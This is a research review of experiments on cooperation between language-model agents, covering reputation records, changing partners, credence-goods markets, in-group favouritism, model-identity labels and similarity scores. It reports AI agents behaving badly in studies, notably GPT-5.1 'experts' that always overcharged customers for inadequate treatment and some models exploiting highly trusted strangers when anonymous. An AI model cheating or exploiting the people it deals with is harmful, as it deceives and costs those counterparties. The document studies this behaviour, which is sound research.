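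According to the calculation in the first section, a visible record should deter defection as well as a fixed partner does. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the agents have trouble using records. A contract changes the payoffs openly, whereas an agent with a list of past actions has to interpret it, predict from it and decide how to respond. The extra information in the chained records may have made them harder to use.

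Results from a fifth game, the stag hunt, suggest that the models are not generally unable to read records. In this game, a player does best by cooperating if its partner also cooperates, so it has no reason to exploit a cooperator and only needs to trust its partner. The models averaged 3.67 points out of 5 in a single round, 4.79 with a fixed partner and 4.96 with changing partners and simple records. Changing partners therefore did not lower their scores when they had no temptation to defect. In the four dilemmas, by contrast, they had to work out what a defection in the record meant and whether their own cooperation would benefit them later.

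The mixture of models may also matter. In the repeated game, two models that cooperate with each other can do so undisturbed for 15 rounds. When partners change, the same two models keep meeting others that defect, and an agent that defects in return damages its own record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents could spoil everyone's interactions. They did not test changing partners in a group of agents that all use one model, which would have separated this effect from the effect of changing partners.

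### Three results that run against expectation

With changing partners, agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history yet. They still distinguished cooperators from defectors, and defected between 80% and 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected.

The design may contribute to this, because agents can also see the two rounds before the last one, and a partner that cooperated in the last round may have defected in one of those. An agent may also defect because it has a defection in its own record and expects its partner to punish it. Neither explanation involves misreading the game, but the agents' written reasoning suggests that they rarely thought about returning favours. A judge model, GPT-5.2, sorted that reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. Reciprocity appeared occasionally in the repeated game but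 not in the reputation versions, where 58% of decisions mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies.

Tewolde and colleagues reran the prisoner's dilemma with different settings and report that a lower δ, which shortens the expected game, and a shorter history were both associated with more cooperation among changing partners. A lower δ should reduce cooperation, because it makes a good reputation less valuable. The table shows cooperation rates calculated from their average payoffs, weighted by round as before.

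| Rounds shown | δ | Same partner | Changing partners, simple records | Changing partners, chained records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 86% | 54% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 84% | 32% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 85% | 49% | 54% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 85% | 42% | 41% |

The version with simple records is the only one in which cooperation falls steadily as δ rises. Part of that fall may come from the scoring, which gives the first three rounds about two thirds of the weight at δ = 0.7, half at 0.8 and roughly 30% at 0.9. If agents cooperate less as records fill up with defections, the score drops as δ rises even if no agent takes δ into account. Comparing cooperation in the same numbered round at each δ would show whether the scoring contributes to the fall.

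The evidence on history length is weaker. Agents that saw two rounds cooperated more than those that saw three, but those that saw four did no worse than those that saw three, and each setting had only three runs. Chained records did worse than simple ones in all four games at the main setting, but better in two of the five rows above. The evidence for the advantage of a fixed partner is much stronger, because that advantage is at least 31 percentage points in every row.

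Tewolde and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment on people, *Direct versus Indirect Reciprocity* (Dufenberg, Gneezy and colleagues, 2001), which they read as showing that people tended to give more under indirect reciprocity. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the two studies tested different kinds of indirect reciprocity. In the 2001 experiment, people who had received something rewarded someone else out of gratitude, whereas CoopEval's agents had to judge a stranger by how it had treated others. The experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues with shuffled partners is a closer comparison, and people cooperated less with changing partners there too.

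### When the better-scoring models spread

Replicator dynamics, the simulation in which models gain users in proportion to their earnings, lowered the average from 0.072 to 0.021 in the one-shot games but raised it from 0.587 to 0.992 in the repeated game. The largest gains came in the two games where the original mixture did worst. In the traveler's dilemma, the average payoff rose from 3.08 to 5.00, the maximum for two players who cooperate.

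A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows why repetition reverses the direction. Let a share x of the population play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, with δ = 0.8. Two tit-for-tat players average 2 points a round. A defector that meets tit-for-tat gets 3 points once and 1 point afterwards, an average of 1.4, while its partner averages 0.8. Two defectors average 1. The two kinds of player therefore earn

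- tit-for-tat: 2x + 0.8(1 − x) = 0.8 + 1.2x
- always defect: 1.4x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 0.4x

Reciprocators playing tit-for-tat earn more and can take over once they make up more than a quarter of the population, whereas cooperators in one-shot games lose at any share.

Tewolde and colleagues did not run the simulation for changing partners, because the payoffs there depend on the whole group and they saw no sensible way to break them down by pairs of models. Their finding that selection favours cooperation therefore applies only to fixed partners. It is still unknown whether selection would help or hurt a population that relies on records.

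Two other mechanisms, mediation (0.695) and contracts (0.801), scored higher than repetition in the original mixture. With mediation, an agent can let a third party decide for it, and the third party typically cooperates if everyone has delegated and defects otherwise. With contracts, agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. In both cases the agents proposed the designs and voted on them, and selection raised both scores to about 1. Tewolde cautions that CoopEval compares particular implementations rather than whole families of mechanisms. For example, the reputation versions gave agents no way to agree on a shared rule for judging a record.

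### Small models told that their partners would change

The human comparison comes from Brussels, where Montero-Porras and colleagues had people play a prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds without telling them how many there would be. Players earned 3 points each when both cooperated, 1 each when both defected, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Some played with one partner throughout, and others changed partners every round. As a reminder, the screen showed players only what they and their opponent had done in the previous round, even if that opponent had since been replaced.

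People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled partners. Pairs who stayed together mostly settled into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, while mutual defection was the most common result among shuffled players. Montero-Porras and colleagues say that the first 25 rounds mostly reflect people learning the game.

Gao and Raffo (October 2026) gave the same payoffs to the instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi Mini MoE and Qwen 2.5 7B. They called the actions blue and yellow, told the agent it was a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy, and asked it to maximise its points by answering with a single letter.

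| Player | Cooperation, fixed partner | Cooperation, shuffled partners | Points, fixed partner | Points, shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% | 212 | 157 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 300 | 300 |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% | 289 | 270 |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% | 177 | 248 |

Falcon's cooperation rate stayed above 87% in both conditions, and Llama cooperated somewhat more with shuffled partners than with a fixed one. None of the five models came close to the human pattern, in which cooperation halved. Gao and Raffo conclude that most of the models have a strong default tendency to cooperate, even when the strategic situation changes.

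The design does not isolate the effect of changing partners, however. In the fixed condition, both agents saw the history of their game. In the shuffled condition, Gao and Raffo told one agent that its opponent would change every round, gave it no history of that opponent, and paired it with an agent that had no memory. That agent could not retaliate, so the shuffled opponent was also more forgiving.

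The points in the table show how much this may have mattered. With these payoffs, a player's total over 100 rounds is

100 − (its own cooperative choices) + 3 × (its partner's cooperative choices).

Phi's 248 points with shuffled partners therefore imply that its opponent cooperated in 62 to 66 rounds, depending on whether the published rate covers one player or both. By the same calculation, Phi's partner in the fixed game cooperated in only 33 to 35. Phi may have cooperated more with shuffled partners because it was told that partners would change, because it no longer saw a bad history, or because its opponent had become about twice as cooperative. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Re-pairing a group of agents that all keep their memories would remove the last one.

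Gao and Raffo ran no significance tests, because their data did not meet the assumptions of the tests they considered, and they appear to have played only one 100-round game per model and condition. Even if the rounds were independent, which they are not, chance alone would typically produce a difference about as large as Gemma's 5-point drop. Qwen's perfect score may reflect a preference for the letter B, which always stood for cooperation and came first, as L did in Pal and colleagues' prompts. Qwen's opponent never defected, so the game could not show whether Qwen would respond to a defection.

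### The first move against an unknown opponent

Tonini and Galke (August 2025) tested whether a theory of human cooperation applies to language-model agents. According to the theory, repeated dealings and rivalry between groups each fail to sustain cooperation reliably, but together they produce it, even between people who are meeting for the first time. The researchers set up tournaments for two teams of three agents, with all six running on the same model (Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 reasoning or Cogito 14B).

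There were three conditions. With repeated play only, every agent met every other agent in a match of several rounds. With group competition only, agents met only members of the other team, and the team with the higher total won. The combined condition had both, so agents met teammates as well as rivals. Either side could leave a match after any round. Each agent also had a limited number of rounds for the whole tournament, so it could not play every match to its full length.

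In the first round of each match, the prompt listed the opponent's name and group as unknown. But every five rounds, the model wrote, criticised and revised a strategic plan with access to all of its past matches, including those with earlier partners, and it took that plan into account in each later decision.

| Model | First moves: repeated play | First moves: group competition | First moves: both | All moves: repeated play | All moves: group competition | All moves: both |
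|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 27% | 26% | 39% | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 29% | 29% | 43% | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 61% | 71% | 65% | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition, both on first moves and overall. Cogito cooperated most under group competition alone. It also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game. Tonini and Galke suspect that it was not really following the strategy.

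They call the first-move figures one-shot cooperation, but the agents knew that a match could continue for several rounds. As in the opening rounds of Affonso's games, an agent may have cooperated to do better over the rest of the match.

The increase on first moves is also less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest. For Qwen3, the interval is 20% to 34% with repeated play alone and 31% to 47% in the combined condition. These widths result from treating all 150 first moves in a condition as independent, but the moves came from five tournaments in which the same agents kept revising their plans in response to one another.

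A more basic problem is that the stated goal changed along with the tournament. Tonini and Galke asked agents to maximise their personal score under repeated play, their group's score under group competition, and both in the combined condition. With the payoffs in the prompt (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a defector and 0 for a cooperator when their choices differ), an agent maximising its team's score should always cooperate with a teammate, because this adds 1 point to the team's total if the teammate cooperates and 3 points if it defects. Most of the extra cooperation in the combined condition came from matches between teammates, so the agents may simply have followed the instruction.

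The same arithmetic can account for the first moves, even though the agents did not know whom they faced. In the combined condition, two of an agent's five possible opponents are teammates. Cooperating with a rival loses the team 2 points if the rival cooperates and 1 point if it defects. Averaged over all five opponents, cooperating in a single round lowers the team's total by 0.8 points if the unknown opponent cooperates and raises it by 0.6 if it defects. An agent that counts only its team's points should therefore cooperate with an unknown opponent whenever it expects cooperation less than about 43% of the time. Under group competition alone, every opponent is a rival, so cooperating always loses the team points in that round. Giving agents the same goal in all three would show whether the goal accounts for all of the difference between the conditions.

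### Markets where customers may or may not recognise the seller

Erlei and Meub's market is further from the standard games. It models services such as car repair, in which the seller both diagnoses the problem and fixes it, and the customer cannot judge what was needed. Economists call the sellers experts. Four experts and four customers, all running on GPT-5.1, traded under the following rules:

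- Each customer has a serious or a minor problem, with equal probability, and only the experts know which.
- A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only a minor problem. An expensive one costs 6 and fixes either.
- Each expert posts a price for each treatment, and each customer picks an expert or stays out.
- A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and staying out is worth 1.6.

In the version without further rules, an expert earns the most from a customer by giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. Cooperation requires the customer to enter the market and the expert to treat the customer honestly.

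In the one-shot version of this market, GPT-5.1 experts always intended to cheat in this way, both when they had no stated objective and when Erlei and Meub told them to maximise their own payoff. Customers entered the market only when the experts' objective was to maximise the combined payoff of both sides, and those experts charged so little that they lost money.

The repeated version lasted 16 rounds, and everyone knew the number. In half of these markets, experts kept numbered labels and the same position in the prompt throughout, so customers could recognise them from round to round. In the other half, the program switched unnumbered labels at random between rounds and shuffled the order, so a customer could not link an expert to any past purchase. In both halves the same eight agents traded, and each customer saw only the history of its own dealings. That history was informative because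 a customer whose serious problem remained unsolved had paid and got nothing, and so could tell that the treatment was inadequate.

The table covers the market without further rules. The human figures, which Erlei and Meub use for comparison, come from a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. In the last column, 0% means that everyone stays out and 100% means that the market produces the largest total it can.

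| Experts | Customers can recognise them | Customers who enter | Serious problems treated cheaply | Possible gains realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | no | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| People | yes | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | no | 77% | 100% | 47% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | yes | 88% | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | no | 67% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | yes | 78% | 100% | 19% |
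| GPT-5.1, fairness | no | 100% | 2% | 89% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | yes | 99% | 5% | 85% |

Repetition brought customers into the market even when they could not recognise anyone. With self-interested experts, almost no customer entered at the opening prices. The experts then cut their prices, and from the fourth round nearly every customer entered. The customers were responding to price. Direct reciprocity toward a particular expert cannot explain their entry, because they had no way to tell which expert had cheated them.

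Customers entered the market about 11 percentage points more often when they could recognise the experts, whether the experts had no objective or pursued their own payoff. Experts with no objective cheated somewhat less when customers could recognise them, and customers' total income over the 16 rounds rose from $103 to $184. Experts who pursued their own payoff cheated every time, with or without recognition, and recognition lowered customers' income from $160 to $55, when they would have made $102 by staying out. These customers could see which experts had left their problems unsolved, but they kept buying whenever the price was low enough.

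The customers' focus on price also concentrated the market. In the version without further rules, an expert with any customers served about three of the four, compared with about 1.5 when people played. Because the players know which round is last, backward induction predicts that purely self-interested players will behave the same whether or not they recognise their partners, so the experts' persistent cheating fits the theory. The customers' behaviour is harder to defend, because a customer that had learned from its losses would have stayed out of the market.

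Erlei and Meub also ran markets in which customers could see which treatment they received, so experts could no longer overcharge. Recognition raised the combined income of customers and experts from $158 to $201 with self-interested experts, and from $129 to $242 with experts that had no objective. But the experts still gave the cheap treatment for at least 97% of serious problems. With self-interested experts, most of the gain came from lower opening prices that attracted customers sooner.

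The experts' instructions had a much larger effect than recognition did. Telling experts to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer cut inadequate treatment from 100% to 2% in markets where customers could not recognise them. Without that instruction, the threat of losing a customer who remembered them did little to make experts honest.

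## Experiments that change only what an agent knows about its partner

Erlei and Meub kept the same eight agents trading in each market and compared markets where customers could recognise a seller with markets where they could not. Other researchers have used similar designs to separate three meanings of "identified": the agent recognises its partner, sees the partner's record, or knows which model the partner runs on. The experimenter keeps the game the same and changes only a name, a score or a label in the prompt.

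### The same partner under a new name

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran the largest of these experiments, with about 4,400 small societies across fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. A typical society has eight agents, named A1 to A8, split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divides 10 points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. A log in its prompt lists the gifts it has made and received and shows everyone's group.

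Each agent then divides points between two candidates, one from each group, in a series of one-shot decisions. Chen varies one thing at a time, such as whether the log appears or whether the candidates have group labels. Favouritism is the number of points given to the candidate from the agent's own group minus the number given to the other.

Many models went on favouring their own group after Chen removed the labels from the decision, but the agents still had the log and could look up which group a handle such as A7 belonged to. Earlier researchers had taken such results as a sign of lasting group bias. Chen tested this by giving the same two candidates fresh random handles and leaving the log unchanged. With the labels hidden and the handles replaced, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, though two of these, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-6 Astra, had shown little to begin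 with. It dropped by 5.9 points on GPT-4.1 and by 10 on GPT-5.6 Luna, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from 6.58 to 0.11.

When the labels were visible, the new handles barely affected favouritism, which changed by at most 0.4 points in 11 models and at most 1.4 in the other four. An agent that can read "Blue" beside a candidate doesn't need to know who the candidate is, but without the label it depends on finding the candidate's name in its log.

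### Why a cost to giving changes the results

Chen ran the decision in two versions. In the costless version, the agent must give away all 10 points and receives nothing. In the costly version, it may keep as many as it likes. The table separately shows the effect of the label without a log and the effect of adding the log when the label is visible.

| Model | Label, giving is free | Label, giving is costly | Log, giving is free | Log, giving is costly |
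|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When an agent divides points between two unknown candidates and can keep none itself, only the label distinguishes them, and the agent loses nothing by following it. With many models, agents gave 80% to 100% of the points to their own group based on the label alone, so the log could have little further effect. Deleting the sentence that told the agent it would receive nothing either way reduced the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to 25%, and letting the agent keep points reduced it to zero.

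Part of the change in favouritism arises because agents gave away more points. Without a log, agents in the costly version kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their 10 points, and an agent that keeps 6 cannot show more than 4 points of favouritism. With a log, nearly all the models kept less than 3. An agent that always sends three quarters of its gifts to its own group shows favouritism of 3 − 1 = 2 if it keeps 6 points and 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 if it keeps none, although it is equally partial in both cases. Chen reports the extra generosity as a separate finding, but the points measure combines it with partiality. This matters less for the models that, after seeing the log, sent every point they gave away to their own group, since their partiality had reached its maximum.

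The size of the log's effect also depends on the prompt's wording. Rewording the prompt in plain prose removed the effect on GPT-4.1 Mini, so Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for the nine models that showed the effect under every wording.

### When a partner's own record contradicts its group's

To find out what agents learn from the log, Chen replaced the ten live rounds with invented ones. In one script, each group favours itself. In another, the agent's own group favours the other group. In a third, the groups favour themselves, but the candidate from the agent's own group gave it 0 to 2 points every time and the outsider gave it 8 to 10. Two others show only the agent's own past gifts or only everyone else's. The agent doesn't see labels when it decides, and giving reduces its own points.

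| Model | Each group favours itself | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider | Only the agent's own gifts | Only others' gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.97 | −5.04 | 4.31 | 5.07 | 4.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | −6.44 | −1.62 | 5.36 | 5.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | −9.01 | −8.85 | 6.33 | 8.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | −6.72 | −7.51 | 0.23 | 4.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | −5.44 | −0.24 | 5.23 | 6.52 |
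| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | −5.91 | −4.80 | 1.61 | 3.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | −3.23 | −4.02 | −0.28 | 0.65 |

When one partner was a stingy insider and the other a generous outsider, the eleven stronger OpenAI models went by each partner's record and gave more to the outsider. The four smallest (GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.4 Mini) gave more to the insider who had treated them badly. Showing the labels made some mid-sized models favour their own group more. GPT-4.1, for example, moved from −1.6 to +0.5.

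Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have watched, and every OpenAI model reversed its favouritism when its own group favoured the other side. The agents may partly be repaying gifts, because in the script where groups favour themselves, the insiders are also the ones who gave generously to the agent. But repayment cannot explain all of the favouritism, because after live rounds 13 of the 15 models also favoured labelled strangers from their own group who had never given them anything. Agents may also be acting consistently with their own past behaviour, since GPT-4.1 Mini showed as much favouritism after reading only its own gifts as after reading only the others'.

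In live play, GPT-6 Astra split the points 5 and 5 in 590 of 592 replies, but it showed 5.61 points of favouritism when given a script in which each group favours itself. Its live play stayed even because every agent opened with an equal split, so the log then contained only equal splits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in much the same way. If either model had been tested only against copies of itself, it would have seemed impartial, even though it would copy favouritism from others. Claude Opus 5.5 copied its group when the group was generous to outsiders, but hardly at all when the group favoured itself.

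In other scripts, two named members of the agent's own group turn on it for five rounds. When later asked to divide 10 points between one of these two and an uninvolved outsider, agents on 14 of 15 models gave the wrongdoer about 0. Agents on the strong models still did so fifteen quiet rounds later, even if the wrongdoers had apologised or returned the points. A public reprimand by the rest of the group did the most to restore the agent's attachment to the group, but the wrongdoers still got nothing. When an uninvolved group member cheated, agents stopped giving to that member, but their treatment of the rest of the group changed by less than a point on 14 models.

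### A stranger's score and an audience

Chen's agents usually knew their candidates, but in SODE, Jung and colleagues tested how their five small open models treat a stranger whose record they can see. Each trial is a one-round prisoner's dilemma. The agent sees the stranger's recent actions and a public score from −5 to +5, which adds a point for each cooperation and subtracts one for each defection. In half the trials, the prompt states that the agent's choice will be recorded, change its own score and be visible to future opponents. In the other half, it states that the choice is anonymous.

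| | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with high scorers (+3 to +5) minus cooperation with low scorers (−5 to −3) | 0.532 | 0.372 |
| Cooperation when the act is public minus cooperation when it is anonymous | 0.116 | 0.039 |

In a single round, an agent's only selfish reason to cooperate is that it has an audience. The stranger's score changed the reasoning models' behaviour more than four times as much as the audience did, and the instruction-tuned models' behaviour more than nine times as much. The agents were much more ready to reward a stranger's good reputation than to protect their own.

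An agent could reasonably ignore the future opponents, since they never appear and the prompt never converts reputation into points. Some reasoning models did seem to respond to the incentive, though. When their choice was anonymous, they sometimes defected more against a stranger with a perfect score of +5 than against one with +4, as if a very trustworthy partner were safe to exploit. The score and the list of actions always agreed, so the trials cannot show which one the agents used.

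SODE's reasoning models cooperated more than its instruction-tuned ones when they had no information about the stranger, but this result is much less secure because it comes from only ten of the 1,010 trials. It is therefore weak evidence against Li and Shirado's finding that reasoning makes models more selfish.

### An anonymous society with a few steadfast members

Jung and colleagues also built a society in which agents cannot recognise one another. Five agents running the same model play one match in every pairing, ten matches in all, and each match is a prisoner's dilemma of exactly ten rounds. An agent sees its current match in full and the earlier ones without names, so it knows how agents in this society have tended to behave but not whether its current partner has cheated it before.

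In some societies, an extra prompt told two of the five agents to cooperate by default, answer a defection mildly and briefly, and not defect near the end. The table compares the other three agents, which didn't get this prompt, with the agents in a society without these steadfast cooperators.

| Model | Cooperation rate of unprompted agents | First defection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | +14.2 points | 1.3 rounds later |
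| DeepSeek | +11.8 points | 0.5 rounds later |
| Olmo | +0.9 points | no real change |
| Llama | −11.5 points | no change |
| Gemma | −8.9 points | 2.9 rounds earlier |

Jung and colleagues describe this as a spillover that improves behaviour only among reasoning models, though Olmo, again, is a reasoning model that barely responded. The comparison also doesn't show whether cooperation spilled over to pairs without a steadfast member, because it pools all four of an unprompted agent's matches. Two of its four partners are now steadfast cooperators, so if it only reciprocates within each match, its cooperation rate will rise even if it treats the other two exactly as before. For Qwen3, a rise of about 28 points in the two matches with steadfast partners would produce the whole increase.

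Llama and Gemma may have taken advantage of partners who were slow to retaliate, although the pooled rates cannot confirm that either. The steadfast agents cooperated less when only two of the five agents had the prompt than when all five did, by 3.5 points on Qwen3 and 23.5 on Gemma. Jung and colleagues did not run the same society with named agents, so it is unknown how much anonymity reduced cooperation.

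### Labels that name the partner's model

An agent that knows only which model its partner runs on cannot tell whether that copy cheated it earlier. If many agents run on the same model, the agent also cannot punish only the one that cheated.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such labels split a group whose members share a goal. Each group had 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five open-weight model families (Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM). In one game, the agents must elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In another, they vote members out by a two-thirds majority until only a small group remains. In every round, each agent casts a vote and sends it, with a short message, to two others of its choice. The whole group succeeds or fails together, so no agent gains by supporting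 its own family.

Del Giudice and colleagues recorded how often an agent's next vote matched the vote another agent had sent it, and used a standard algorithm to find clusters of agents who followed one another. They then measured how well the clusters matched the model families, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match. Some groups saw no family labels, some saw the true labels, and some saw shuffled labels, so that an agent running on Gemma might appear to everyone, itself included, as Qwen. Each range below covers six combinations of group size and family balance, with 50 runs each.

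| | No labels | True labels | Shuffled labels: match with the label shown | Shuffled labels: match with the true family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electing a leader | 0.02–0.08 | 0.24–0.53 | 0.18–0.35 | 0.04–0.18 |
| Voting members out | 0.02–0.08 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.55–0.69 | 0.03–0.29 |

The clusters followed the label shown, regardless of which model was behind it. Clusters also formed when colours such as teal and coral replaced the family names, so the effect does not depend on what models have learned about one another's reputations. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable to it, but this was true with or without labels.

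The clusters slowed the groups down. On average, groups with labels needed 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens to decide, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. Labelled groups succeeded 4% less often than unlabelled ones when nine agents elected a leader, and 39% less often when twelve agents voted members out. When groups elected a leader to answer difficult science questions, the labelled groups were also right about a tenth less often.

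No agent can gain by exploiting another in these coordination games, so the results do not show that a label makes agents defect. The clusters also need not come from loyalty. Agents who must choose a leader among near-identical candidates need some criterion, and a label is one of the few available. If each family settles on its own label, the group splits even though no agent meant to favour its own kind. Hiding the labels removes the problem under either explanation, and Del Giudice and colleagues recommend that developers keep such information in the coordinating software and out of the agents' prompts.

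### Told that the partner is itself

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) had two agents play 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent receives 10 points a round and contributes as many as it likes to a pot, which grows by 60% before the two split it equally. A contributed point returns only 0.8 points to the agent that gave it, so each agent gains by holding back. The study paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B. Half the prompts described the partner as another AI agent, and half falsely described it as the agent's own model. Each prompt also asked the agent to prioritise collective welfare, asked it to prioritise its own payoff, or set no goal.

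Long and Teplica then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts that no longer restated the partner's identity every round or asked for reasoning before each contribution. The table shows, for pairs of agents with the same goal, how many more points per round each model contributed when told it was playing itself.

| Model | Collective goal | No goal | Selfish goal | Repeat: collective | Repeat: no goal | Repeat: selfish |
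|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +0.51 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.18 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.19 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.17 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | +0.11 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.40 | −0.63 |

In the original experiment, selfish agents became more generous toward a supposed copy. That makes sense if an agent expects its copy to choose as it does, because each point it contributes then returns 1.6 points instead of 0.8. This reasoning doesn't explain why agents with a collective goal became less generous. Long and Teplica suggest that these agents may have grown wary of a partner with their own abilities, but the models rarely mentioned this in their reasoning.

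In the repeat, the average size of the effect across all 36 combinations of model and goals fell from 1.8 points to 0.4, although Long and Teplica describe it as slightly less pronounced. For selfish pairs, the effect changed sign on two of the four models. Restating the partner's name every round may have caused much of the original result. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes mentioned the reminders in its reasoning, once citing the seventh as a sign of "increasing emphasis on the competitive framing".

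In a final experiment, four copies of one model played together, so the statement was true. Sonnet 4 with a collective goal contributed up to about 2.5 points more when it knew it faced copies, the reverse of its earlier behaviour. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. The label can change contributions, but whether it raises or lowers them depends on the goal, the wording and the number of players.

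The largest set of results on copies comes from *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which told thirteen models that their counterpart in a one-shot game ran the same model. It scored their joint payoff so that 0 is the game's worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint result. In the prisoner's dilemma, most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, and GPT-5.6 Luna between 0.47 and 0.60, so they achieved a good part of the gains from cooperation. The study had no condition in which models weren't told this about their counterpart, so we can't tell how much of the cooperation came from telling them.

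The experiments also included games where the players do best by choosing different actions. In these, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. Two copies of a model with the same information tend to make the same choice, which helps in a prisoner's dilemma but hurts when they need to take different roles.

### Similarity as a reason to cooperate

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) replaced the yes-or-no label with a score from 0% to 100%, which told each of nine models how similar it was to its partner in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When they ran the game without mentioning similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

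Their theory explains why a score might matter. Suppose two agents plan to cooperate and one considers defecting. Let b be the chance that a similar partner changes its mind in the same way. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the first section, defecting then earns

1 × b + 3 × (1 − b) = 3 − 2b,

against 2 for cooperating, so cooperation is at least as good when b ≥ 0.5. The same calculation starting from mutual defection shows that switching to cooperation earns 2b instead of 1. Above 0.5, mutual defection is therefore no longer stable. No later round appears anywhere in this argument, and neither does a punishment.

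Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar partner will do. Evidential decision theory allows this. Causal decision theory holds that the agent should count only what its choice causes, so it should defect even against an exact copy, because it cannot change the copy's choice.

| Model | Response to a rising similarity score |
|---|---|
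| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | defects at 0%, reaches full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperates most, 70% of the time, at a score of 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | defects at every score |
| GPT-4o | mixes both actions at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rises |

GPT-5.4 Mini tended to reason causally, treating the partner as a separate decision-maker. Others read the score as the probability that the partner would choose the same action as them. Most of these assumed that a partner who did not match them would defect, which again gives a threshold of 0.5. A few assumed that it would choose the opposite of their own action, which makes cooperating better only for scores above 0.75, because cooperating earns 2b and defecting earns 3 − 2b. The observed switching points lie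 above 0.5 and around 0.75.

The agents seem to have had little concern for their partner. A judge model found that their own payoff was important in their reasoning at all scores, while the welfare of both players was mostly absent. At high scores, up to 96% of the texts contained the argument that similar reasoners will make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether agents expected the partner to reason as they did, not on whether the partner ran the same model.

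Most of the models responded to similarity scores without checking that they measured anything relevant. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from a particular test, such as one of moral dilemmas or expert knowledge, and cooperation hardly varied with the test. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even when the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified those scores as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but gave no number.

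Kundu and colleagues then computed real similarity scores from the models' answers. With scores based on expert-knowledge questions, which the models answered very differently, the average payoff was 1.02, close to the payoff from universal defection. With scores based on moral dilemmas, it was 1.73, or about 72% of the possible gain. After reading a partner's answers and explanations, the models judged themselves highly similar to it on every test, including the expert-knowledge one.

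Kundu and colleagues rank the 72% second among the mechanisms in CoopEval, behind contracts and ahead of mediation. They seem to be comparing a prisoner's dilemma score with averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, CoopEval's models scored 0.77 with a fixed partner, so repeated play did at least as well there.

Unlike recognition, a similarity score can support cooperation in a single encounter between strangers, but only if the agent accepts the reasoning behind it. The score is also easy to fake. Several of these models trusted a stranger because of a made-up score, whereas a false name helps a cheat little unless it comes with a good record.

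### Changing the memory behind an agent

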